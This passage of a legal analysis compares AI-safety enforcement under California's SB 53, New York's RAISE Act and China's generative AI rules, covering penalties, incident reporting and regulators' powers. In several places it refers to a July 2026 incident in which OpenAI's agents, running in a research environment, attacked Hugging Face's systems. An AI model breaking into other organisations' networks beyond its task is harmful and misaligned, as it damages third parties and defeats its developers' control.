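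OpenAI could also argue that the Legislature considered the dangers of frontier models when it passed SB 53 and deliberately chose narrow duties. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that courts cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that another law clearly permits. This argument would be hard to win because SB 53 does not permit anyone to let agents attack other companies, and it leaves remedies under existing law intact.

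Bonta's choice exposes a gap in California's AI law. The breaches were a clear warning that developers can lose control of their models. Legislators wrote SB 53 for catastrophic risks, but the attorney general relied on general laws that also cover misleading advertisements and polluted rivers. The court may still be the first to interpret SB 53 if he uses it as the "unlawful" act. Otherwise, developers would learn little about what SB 53 requires from a decision in his favour.

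### The agreement of 2025

Bonta also had influence over OpenAI outside SB 53 and the consumer laws, because as California's attorney general he supervises charities in the state. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it restructured in 2025, it needed him not to object. He cleared the plan after signing a binding agreement with OpenAI that included commitments on security.

Under the restructuring, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation oversees the business, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The agreement also requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but the agents attacked Hugging Face from a research environment. Blocking a release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident, unless the committee also examines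 how the company runs its tests.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, assessed the company's compliance in September, after the breach. It found early signs that the foundation was not overseeing the business as closely as it was meant to under the agreements, and suggested that the foundation might lack the staff and access to do so. The campaign acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

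Bonta named both the foundation and the business as defendants. The title page does not cite the 2025 agreement as a ground for the suit, but he could use it as evidence of what OpenAI had promised and what its leaders knew about the risks. He could also try to enforce the agreement itself. But its commitments bind only OpenAI, so he has no similar agreement to enforce against Anthropic or any other developer that never needed his approval for a restructuring.

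### Getting answers from the companies

Both authorities found the companies' first answers inadequate. The Commission could turn the voluntary exchange into a formal request, and it can fine a company by its own decision if the reply to such a request is incomplete. But Bonta had already used his formal power to demand information when he served the subpoena.

Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, which might have taken months. By suing, he can use discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. His lawyers can request internal messages and question OpenAI's engineers and executives under oath, and a judge can punish the company for withholding evidence.

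OpenAI can fight each discovery request, and a judge may keep sensitive evidence confidential. The company can also ask the judge to dismiss the case before much of the evidence comes out. If OpenAI settles early, the public may never learn what happened in most of the 80 incidents.

The Commission's process is less public and leaves more room for cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic can still correct or add to their replies before the Commission decides whether to open proceedings, and they have good reason to do so while a fine is only a possibility. But the Commission does not have to publish the replies, and by 6 December it had not said whether it considered them complete.

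## New York's RAISE Act: a supervising office and rising penalties

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives developers nearly the same duties as California's SB 53 but adds a permanent office to supervise them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

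Some published commentary describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it in the new year, through what New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. The amendment, S 8828, which Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the entire first version.

### Registering with the office

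The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs.

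However, registration is not a licence, because the Act does not let DIGIT refuse or revoke it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50% or more. The statement need not cover the safety of the company's models. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see who is missing.

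If a company operates without filing, or leaves false information in its statement uncorrected, DIGIT can impose its fine of 1,000 dollars a day without going to court. It can also levy an amount equal to any unpaid fees, but it cannot order the company to stop operating. A company that refused to register for a whole year would owe 365,000 dollars in daily fines, which is very little for a business with revenue above 500 million dollars.

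Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". This is fair for rulemaking but overstates the enforcement power, because DIGIT cannot fine a developer for hiding an incident, misleading the public or breaking its own framework. Davis Polk, another law firm, more accurately writes that the office will enforce "certain provisions".

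The attorney general can probably also sue a company that does not register. The Act lets her sue a large developer for failing to submit a required document, and a disclosure statement appears to be one. The company would then risk a penalty of up to a million dollars in addition to DIGIT's daily fines.

Large developers pay for DIGIT's work in "pro rata shares", although the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. These fees should make it easier for DIGIT to hire staff, which it has only just begun to do. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the state had appointed Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes'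 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register.

DIGIT may have duties beyond the RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes Hochul's original plan for an office that would oversee New York's AI and digital technology laws generally.

### What happens to an incident report

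All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot put off the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

The shorter deadline helps only if the company has to report the event. New York's definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not have qualified in New York either. The 2025 bill's broader definition covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of serious harm.

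DIGIT must review each report from a developer. It may send the report to other government bodies, and it must consider sending it to the attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services has to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before it forwards a report, while DIGIT may consider them but doesn't have to. New York's attorney general is therefore more likely than California's to receive reports that could justify a lawsuit.

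Officials in other states might also receive the reports, because the Act does not limit "other governmental entities" to those in New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The public will learn much less, because the reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law and DIGIT's annual summaries, which begin in January 2028, will contain only anonymized, aggregate information about incidents.

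The Act does not let DIGIT inspect a model or order a developer to fix it. DIGIT can send questions to the contact person named in a company's disclosure statement, but the Act does not expressly require the company to answer.

DIGIT could partly solve this problem by making rules. The Act allows it to consider extra reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or copies of companies' frameworks. If DIGIT adopted a rule requiring a detailed follow-up report and a large developer refused to provide one, the attorney general could argue that the company had failed to submit a document required under the Act, and sue for a penalty. DIGIT's questions would then have some of the force of the European Commission's formal information requests, although a court would have to impose the penalty.

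DIGIT can make rules only to implement the Act, which requires companies to disclose their safety measures and follow their own plans rather than meet a state standard. Hochul has said that New York could look into an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. The state would probably need a new law to make one compulsory.

Neither EconoTimes nor StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) mentions a proposed regulation in its account of the November preparations. New York normally allows 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed in December could not ordinarily take effect before February. DIGIT may so have to start work with only the statute and its registration form.

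### Lawsuits and the three-million-dollar maximum

Only the attorney general can seek the large penalties, and the grounds are essentially the same as in California. The attorney general can act without a referral from DIGIT, and without first warning the company or giving it time to correct the violation.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead this work. The unit was still hiring, and StateScoop reports that it will also help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images. In September, James's office told technology workers about a portal where they can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Such tips could be important because the Act gives her no right to routine information from developers. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, although New York's general labour law protects whistleblowers.

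Penalties depend on severity, up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each "subsequent violation". California's maximum stays at one million for repeat violations. The Act does not specify whether a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalised the company for an earlier one.

The Act's higher maximum depends on an earlier violation, not an earlier judgment. A company would argue that it is nonetheless meant for developers that ignore a judgment against them. That is a sensible reason to punish repeat violations more severely, and courts tend to read penalty laws narrowly. But New York's legislators have explicitly required an earlier judgment elsewhere. The state's law on repeat felons, for example, applies only if a court sentenced the offender for the earlier crime before the new one took place.

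The US Supreme Court read a similar provision literally in *Deal v. United States* (1993). A federal law set a longer sentence for a "second or subsequent" gun conviction, and the Court applied it to a man whose convictions all came from one trial. Congress later changed the law to require an earlier final conviction. *Deal* was a criminal case and does not bind New York's courts on the RAISE Act. Still, the more natural reading of the Act is that an earlier violation is enough for the higher penalty, and that the attorney general can prove both violations in the same lawsuit.

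If a developer failed three times in a row to send DIGIT its quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, the maximum penalty on the attorney general's reading would be seven million dollars, with one million for the first failure and three million for each of the other two. If the higher maximum required an earlier judgment, the total could not exceed three million dollars.

The Act is less clear about how to count a violation that lasts for months. It counts DIGIT's fines by the day, but not the attorney general's penalties, so a company could argue that a missing safeguard is one violation, however long it is missing. The Act also does not address two violations committed at the same moment, neither of which is later than the other.

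Even three million dollars is small by European standards. The Act itself provides only monetary penalties, but it preserves remedies under other laws. One such law, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in a business. Attorney General Letitia James used it in her fraud case against Donald Trump and his company. She could probably use it to make a developer register or follow a framework that it keeps breaking. It would be much harder to use against a company that released a dangerous model but had published the required documents, told the truth and followed its framework, because the RAISE Act does not prohibit such a release.

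### What the first version would have done

The 2025 bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Granted AI summarizes this ban and the original penalties. *Guide to the RAISE Act* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describe who would have received information from developers.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
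|---|---|---|
| Companies facing large penalties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Incident reports | Sent to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Sent to DIGIT |
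| Unredacted safety plan | Open to the attorney general | Kept by the company, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring a copy |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that the bill lost these provisions after technology companies lobbied against it. Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about the release ban, because a developer could not have known in advance what risk a court would consider unreasonable, and a cautious company might have held back a useful model. But vagueness does not justify cutting the penalties by 90%, since a precise rule can also carry a high maximum penalty. The wish to match California probably explains that cut better.

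Supporters nevertheless welcomed the deal. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, called the law "an enormous win" and rejected the idea that innovation and safety conflict, according to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. According to the findings in the final text, the leading developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information, so the state should set a common minimum.

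Less than a year later, at the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second, much broader bill, S 10731. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that have spent more than a billion dollars on developing frontier models over three years, even if they have not released a product. Under the bill, the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model in New York. DIGIT could limit the computing power that companies use to train models or automate AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

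The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to assess companies' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend mostly on what companies volunteer and what employees risk their careers to disclose. He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. Licensed examiners would help with that problem if the state could find enough qualified people independent of the companies.

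The second bill is far from becoming law. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a lighter national policy. In December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" federal policy, Spangler reports.

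JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order does not itself pre-empt, or override, state law. StateScoop describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws, but to stop enforcement the administration would need further action by a federal agency or a successful court case. Until then, California can enforce SB 53, and New York can enforce the RAISE Act from January.

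Congress could override both laws by statute. One proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft when StateScoop wrote about it on 18 November. A coalition of state legislators had urged Congress in June to reject the draft because it would pre-empt state AI laws. It would also authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. James had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have limited the states' power to set their own safeguards.

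Federal rules could be stricter than the states' in some respects. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their AI systems. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this.

A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. The complaint about conflicting laws is fairly weak because New York rewrote its Act to match California's, and a company can use essentially the same framework and transparency report in both states. It must still meet two reporting deadlines and comply with New York's registration and fee requirements, and DIGIT's rules could add further differences. The complaint about national policy is stronger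 because a developer will seldom build a separate model for New York, so the strictest large state may determine what it does everywhere. Hochul responds that somebody has to act, and she called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

StateScoop's November account of the federal dispute does not mention a lawsuit against either state's law. If the task force or a developer sues, it could argue that New York is regulating business in other states, because the Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the affected farmers were outside California.

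A free speech argument may have a better chance. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handle hate speech and other controversial content. A developer could make the same objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. New York could reply that describing the dangers of one's own product is more like an ordinary safety disclosure. The 2024 decision also does not bind federal courts in New York.

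Even if this argument succeeded, part of the Act might survive, because it provides that its other sections stay in force if a court strikes one down. The state could lose the public frameworks and transparency reports but keep registration and confidential incident reports. A developer could also wait to raise these objections until James sues it, which would make the first penalty case slower and riskier for the state.

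## China's generative AI rules: warning, rectification, suspension

In China, a regulator can warn an AI company, order it to correct a violation and suspend its service without going to court. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online services through national, provincial and local offices. China still had no national statute specifically on AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report on official plans to speed up work on one. The CAC's escalation ladder instead comes from several sets of ministry rules and the more general laws they refer to.

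China's most important rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. The heaviest penalty the Measures themselves create is suspension of a service. Large fines, closure and the loss of licences come from statutes, especially the Cybersecurity Law.

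### Legal rank and the limits on penalties

The Administrative Penalty Law determines which penalties each kind of legal instrument can create:

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Any kind |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council (the cabinet) | Regulations on network data security | Any kind except detention |
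| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, by formal order | Interim Measures for generative AI | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines |
| Normative document | Ministries and agencies, by a simpler procedure | Measures on labelling AI content | None |

A departmental rule can also spell out penalties that a higher law already provides. If no higher law covers the conduct, a 2021 State Council notice generally limits the fine to 100,000 yuan (about 15,000 dollars). The limit is 200,000 yuan if the violation concerns people's life and health, or financial security, and has caused harm. Ministries need the State Council's approval to set higher fines.

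Nearly all of China's AI rules belong to the two lower ranks. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes a series of departmental rules and normative documents that regulators have issued since 2022 for different uses of AI. The Interim Measures are a departmental rule because the heads of seven agencies signed them as an order (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). Agencies acting together can issue rules faster than a legislature can pass a law, but they can't give themselves the power to impose fines as large as the EU's.

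### Assessment and filing

The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover an internal test like the ones behind the July 2026 breaches, although the Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone to break into other people's networks.

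Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the CAC if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". (AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces this English wording from China Law Translate.) The phrase comes from earlier internet rules, which apply it to services such as forums, chat groups and live streams where people can express opinions or organise. A chatbot open to the public can easily fall within it.

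Article 17 sets no date for either duty. Under rules from 2018, a company must submit its security assessment before it launches a new service of this kind. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, it may file an algorithm up to ten working days after the service starts. In practice, the CAC runs a separate registration for generative AI services, which companies complete through its provincial offices before they open a service to the public.

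This registration involves testing the model. A 2024 technical document called for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounded political.

Registration works much like a licence, because a company that cannot complete it has little prospect of a lawful public launch. It is not formally a licence, since ministries cannot create licences by departmental rule. Neither the EU AI Act nor New York's RAISE Act makes a model's release depend on approval in this way. The CAC can deal with a problem before release by asking for more tests or changes, and the company loses time and revenue until it satisfies the officials. A count of warnings and fines leaves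 out this pressure.

### Inspections and unlawful output

After launch, providers must cooperate with inspections. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their rules for labelling it, and how their algorithms work. (AGORA's English text has "models" where the Chinese has *guimo*, meaning "scale".) Providers must also give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance", which regulators could interpret to include access to a model.

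The article gives companies fewer safeguards than the EU's rules on information requests and evaluations. It does not require the regulator to state the purpose of an inspection, set a deadline for answers or request documents before asking for technical access. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Many agencies can inspect matters within their duties, including those responsible for education, industry, policing and broadcasting.

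Users can complain directly to these agencies, which they cannot do under the EU's rules for model providers. The ladder can also start with a company's own report. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and tell the authorities. The article includes retraining because removing one answer does not stop a chatbot from producing it again for the next user.

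The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain. The final text sets no fixed period, so a regulator can allow more time for a difficult correction or demand a quick one.

Article 4 covers a very wide range of illegal content, including material that incites subversion, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or harms the nation's image, as well as "fake and harmful information". It also requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of values. Language models regularly make factual mistakes, so a regulator looking for a reason to question a provider can probably find one.

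### The penalty article

Under the first part of Article 21, if a violation of the Interim Measures also breaks the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or another law or administrative regulation, the regulator applies the penalties in that law or regulation. For example, a chatbot company that collects personal information without consent faces the penalties in the Personal Information Protection Law.

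If no higher law provides a penalty, the regulator follows the steps in the Interim Measures. It issues a warning or circulates a notice of criticism, and issues a rectification order, which requires the company to correct the violation within a set period. Article 21 does not specify the length of that period.

If the company refuses to correct the violation, or "the circumstances are serious", the regulator orders it to suspend the service. The Interim Measures do not define "serious", so a regulator can skip the correction period when it considers a case serious enough. They also set no maximum length for a suspension. The article also allows for police penalties and criminal prosecution.

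The draft also included fines and the permanent termination of a service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out that the final text dropped both, and interprets this as a preference for guiding companies to correct their mistakes first. The proposed fines were only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, so removing them made little financial difference to a large company. Removing termination mattered more, although regulators can still close an app under the Cybersecurity Law.

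Even suspension may go beyond what a departmental rule can create. The Administrative Penalty Law treats an order to stop business as a separate kind of penalty, and departmental rules can create only warnings, public criticism and fines on their own. The CAC could reply that suspension is a temporary corrective measure rather than a penalty, or that a higher law supports it in a given case. A company could raise the point in court, because Chinese judges do not have to follow a departmental rule that conflicts with a law, but it would be suing the agency it needs to register its next model.

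### Blocking foreign services

If a service from outside mainland China breaks the Interim Measures or other laws, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies under Article 20 to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice can mean blocking access from the mainland. Article 20 does not give foreign providers a warning or a chance to correct the problem.

Blocking avoids the difficulty of collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in China. It may also disable products that Chinese businesses build on a foreign model through an API. Those businesses may be breaking the rules themselves, because Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

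The Cybersecurity Law gives authorities a similar power to block prohibited information from abroad. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the recent amendment also expanded the law's reach outside the country. If a foreign organisation endangers China's cybersecurity and causes severe consequences, Article 77 allows the police ministry and other national authorities to freeze its assets.

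### Larger fines under the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee adopted the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law governs "network operators", which include anyone who provides a service over a network. 方's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* describes it as the main legal basis for China's lower-ranking rules on online content, and says the amendment increased platforms' liability for failing to police that content.

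The amended law mentions AI in Article 20, but that article only commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision. No penalty attaches to it. The provisions that extend the ladder for AI companies apply to online services in general. The amounts below are from the English translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026):

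| What the company did | First step | If it refuses to correct the violation, or the case is more serious | Gravest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to stop, delete, record or report prohibited content (Article 69) | Correction order, warning and public criticism, with an optional fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan | Fine of 500,000–2 million yuan; the regulator may also suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke licences | Fine of 2–10 million yuan, together with suspension, closure or loss of licences |
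| Neglected basic network security or its response to incidents (Article 61) | Correction order and warning, with an optional fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan | Fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan | Fine of 500,000–2 million yuan for severe consequences, such as a large data leak, and 2–10 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones |
| Failed to verify users' identities where the law requires it (Article 64) | Correction order | Fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan; the regulator may also suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke licences | No higher level |

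Before the amendment, regulators could fine a company for failing to deal with prohibited content only if it refused to correct the failure or the case was serious, and the maximum fine was 500,000 yuan. They can now impose a fine at the first step, and the overall maximum is 10 million yuan. In the most serious content cases, they must also stop the business in some way, at least temporarily.

Article 69 may not cover everything a chatbot writes. One of its two triggers is a company's failure to act on prohibited information that its users publish, but a user who gets an illegal answer in a private conversation has not published anything. The other trigger, ignoring a regulator's demand to stop transmitting prohibited information, fits chatbots better. Regulators must make this demand when they discover such information, and a company that ignores it can face the full range of penalties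 in Article 69. The heaviest content penalties are therefore easiest to apply to an AI provider that has already disobeyed a demand.

Ten million yuan is about 1.5 million dollars at the exchange rate CSET used. That is slightly more than California's maximum for one violation and far less than the EU could fine a large developer. But the Cybersecurity Law also allows regulators to close an app or revoke the company's operating licence, which could end a business. The California and New York AI laws give regulators no comparable power.

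In the gravest content and security cases, the law also fines the managers and staff directly responsible between 200,000 and one million yuan (up to 150,000 dollars). Executives who might ignore a small fine on a large company will probably take a personal one seriously. Regulators must also enter violations in credit records and disclose them publicly, as other laws provide.

The maximum fine is much higher for violations involving personal information. The Cybersecurity Law refers these cases to other legislation, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. An AI company with a turnover of 20 billion yuan could therefore be fined up to 1 billion yuan for misusing customer data, but only up to 10 million yuan for failing to remove prohibited content.

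Article 58 adds a milder step, the regulatory summons ("interview" in CSET's translation), in which officials call in a company's legal representative or head for a talk. Provincial or higher authorities can use it when they find relatively significant security risks or after a security incident. They do not have to establish a violation first, but the company must then make the changes they require.

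### How a company can respond

The Administrative Penalty Law gives companies some protection against these steps. Before imposing a penalty, the regulator must tell the company the facts, reasons and legal basis, and consider its defence. A company facing a large fine, closure or the loss of a licence can also request a hearing, but must do so within five working days. The regulator must normally decide within 90 days of opening a case, far less time than the European Commission took to fine X.

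The company can then ask for an administrative review or sue in court. The penalty generally stays in force in the meantime, so winning a case months later may not help much if the service has lost its users.

China has no general cure period for AI providers, but prompt correction can prevent a penalty. Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law refers regulators to the Administrative Penalty Law's rules on leniency. Under those rules, they do not punish a minor violation that the company corrected promptly and that caused no harm. They may also choose not to punish a first offender if the harm was slight and the company corrected it promptly. More serious violations do not qualify, and regulators may take several steps at once. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) mentions an app company that regulators warned, fined and ordered to correct its data collection in the same case.

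### Algorithms, synthetic media, labels and companions

An AI product can fall under several sets of rules at once. An AI companion that talks with lonely users, for instance, is a generative AI service, uses what Chinese law calls "deep synthesis" (technology that generates or edits text, images, sound or video) and must label its output. The penalty clauses differ, partly because of the instruments' legal rank:

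| Rules | In force | Penalties and other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Warning, public criticism and correction order; then suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Penalties under other laws; regulators may require a suspension when they find a significant security risk |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Warning, public criticism and correction order; then suspension of the service |
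| Content labels | September 2025 | Only those in other laws and rules |
| Human-like companions | July 2026 | Warning or public criticism and correction order; then an order to stop the service, with an optional fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if people's life or health has suffered |

The rules on recommendation algorithms cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank search results or select videos. A chatbot provider that fails to file its algorithm can therefore face a fine under these rules, even though the Interim Measures contain no fines. The CAC can also revoke a filing that a company obtained with false documents.

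The deep synthesis rules, Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), create no penalties, although they are a departmental rule like the Interim Measures. However, Article 21 lets regulators require a provider to suspend new accounts, information updates or other services if they find a relatively large information security risk. They do not have to find a violation or give the company time to correct one. Because deep synthesis includes chatbots, regulators can use this power against most generative AI services. This power is the closest equivalent in China's AI rules to the EU's interim measures.

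The CAC and three other agencies issued the labelling measures in March 2025, requiring visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. As a normative document, the measures cannot create penalties, so they refer regulators to other laws and rules. A missing label on an AI-generated video can still lead to a warning, a correction order and eventually suspension, because Article 12 of the Interim Measures also requires labels on images and video.

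The rules on human-like companions are the newest and the most detailed. The CAC and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. A provider must assess its service's safety and report to the provincial CAC office in situations that include launching the service, adding human-like features, and reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

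The provincial office reviews these reports every year. If a provider has not done the assessment properly, the office must order it to redo the assessment by a deadline and may inspect its premises. App stores must also check the assessment and filing, and must refuse, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. A companion app can therefore become unavailable in app stores before the CAC has penalised its developer.

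Article 30 sets the penalties, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates it into Japanese in full. Like the Interim Measures, it first refers regulators to higher laws. If those contain no penalty, regulators can stop the company from registering new users as soon as they order it to correct a violation. This limits the harm without cutting off existing users. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, regulators order it to stop providing the service.

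The fines match the State Council's limits: 100,000 yuan in ordinary cases and 200,000 where a violation endangered people's lives or health and caused harm. The agencies seem to have gone as far as they could without special approval. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts the higher fine to about 30,000 dollars, which is tiny for a service with millions of users. Of the penalties in the clause, only the order to stop the service is likely to worry a large company.

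Lawyers disagree about whether the companion rules apply to foreign providers. Latham & Watkins think this unlikely because the rules, unlike the Interim Measures, do not mention foreign providers. But 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought that similar wording in the December 2025 draft could cover services offered from abroad to people in China. The dispute matters less for a foreign companion app that generates its own text, because the CAC can have it blocked under the Interim Measures.

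Regulators also completed rules on ethics reviews of AI research in spring 2026. Separate rules on "digital virtual humans", such as computer-generated presenters, were still a draft in late April, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

### Plans for a general AI law

A general AI law could remove many of these limits. Because a law can create any kind of penalty, it could give suspension a firmer legal basis, add fines based on turnover and replace the overlapping clauses with a single escalation ladder. It could also strengthen companies' rights, for example by defining "serious" or setting a minimum time for correction.

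The government has promised such a law several times in 2026. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, said that work on AI legislation would speed up during the year. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its annual agenda in May. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, repeated the promise. According to Caixin, Wang also said that work would speed up on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The escalation steps may therefore still be spread over several instruments, even if a general law is passed.

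Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session at which it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. It also adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, but People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not mention an AI statute. Bills normally go through up to three readings in the Standing Committee, which usually meets every two months, so a general AI law is unlikely to take effect until well into 2027.

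## How Chinese regulators use the ladder: summonses, campaigns and app removals

In several cases from 2025 and 2026, Chinese regulators had an AI product taken offline first and let its developer correct it afterwards. The penalty clause in the Interim Measures normally requires a warning and a correction period before any suspension. The clause does not include removal from an app store. Officials instruct the store to remove the app, and the developer can stop gaining new users without receiving a formal penalty.

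### Who acts

The central CAC decides which problems to tackle, announces campaigns and publishes the results. Its provincial, city and district offices do most of the inspecting, and their methods differ, so a company's treatment depends partly on where it is based. According to a CAC notice of 6 July 2026, Guangdong's office combined technical scans with site visits and summonses, while Zhejiang's had companies improve their models' filters and retest them frequently. Jiangsu's office opened a channel for the public to report five kinds of violation.

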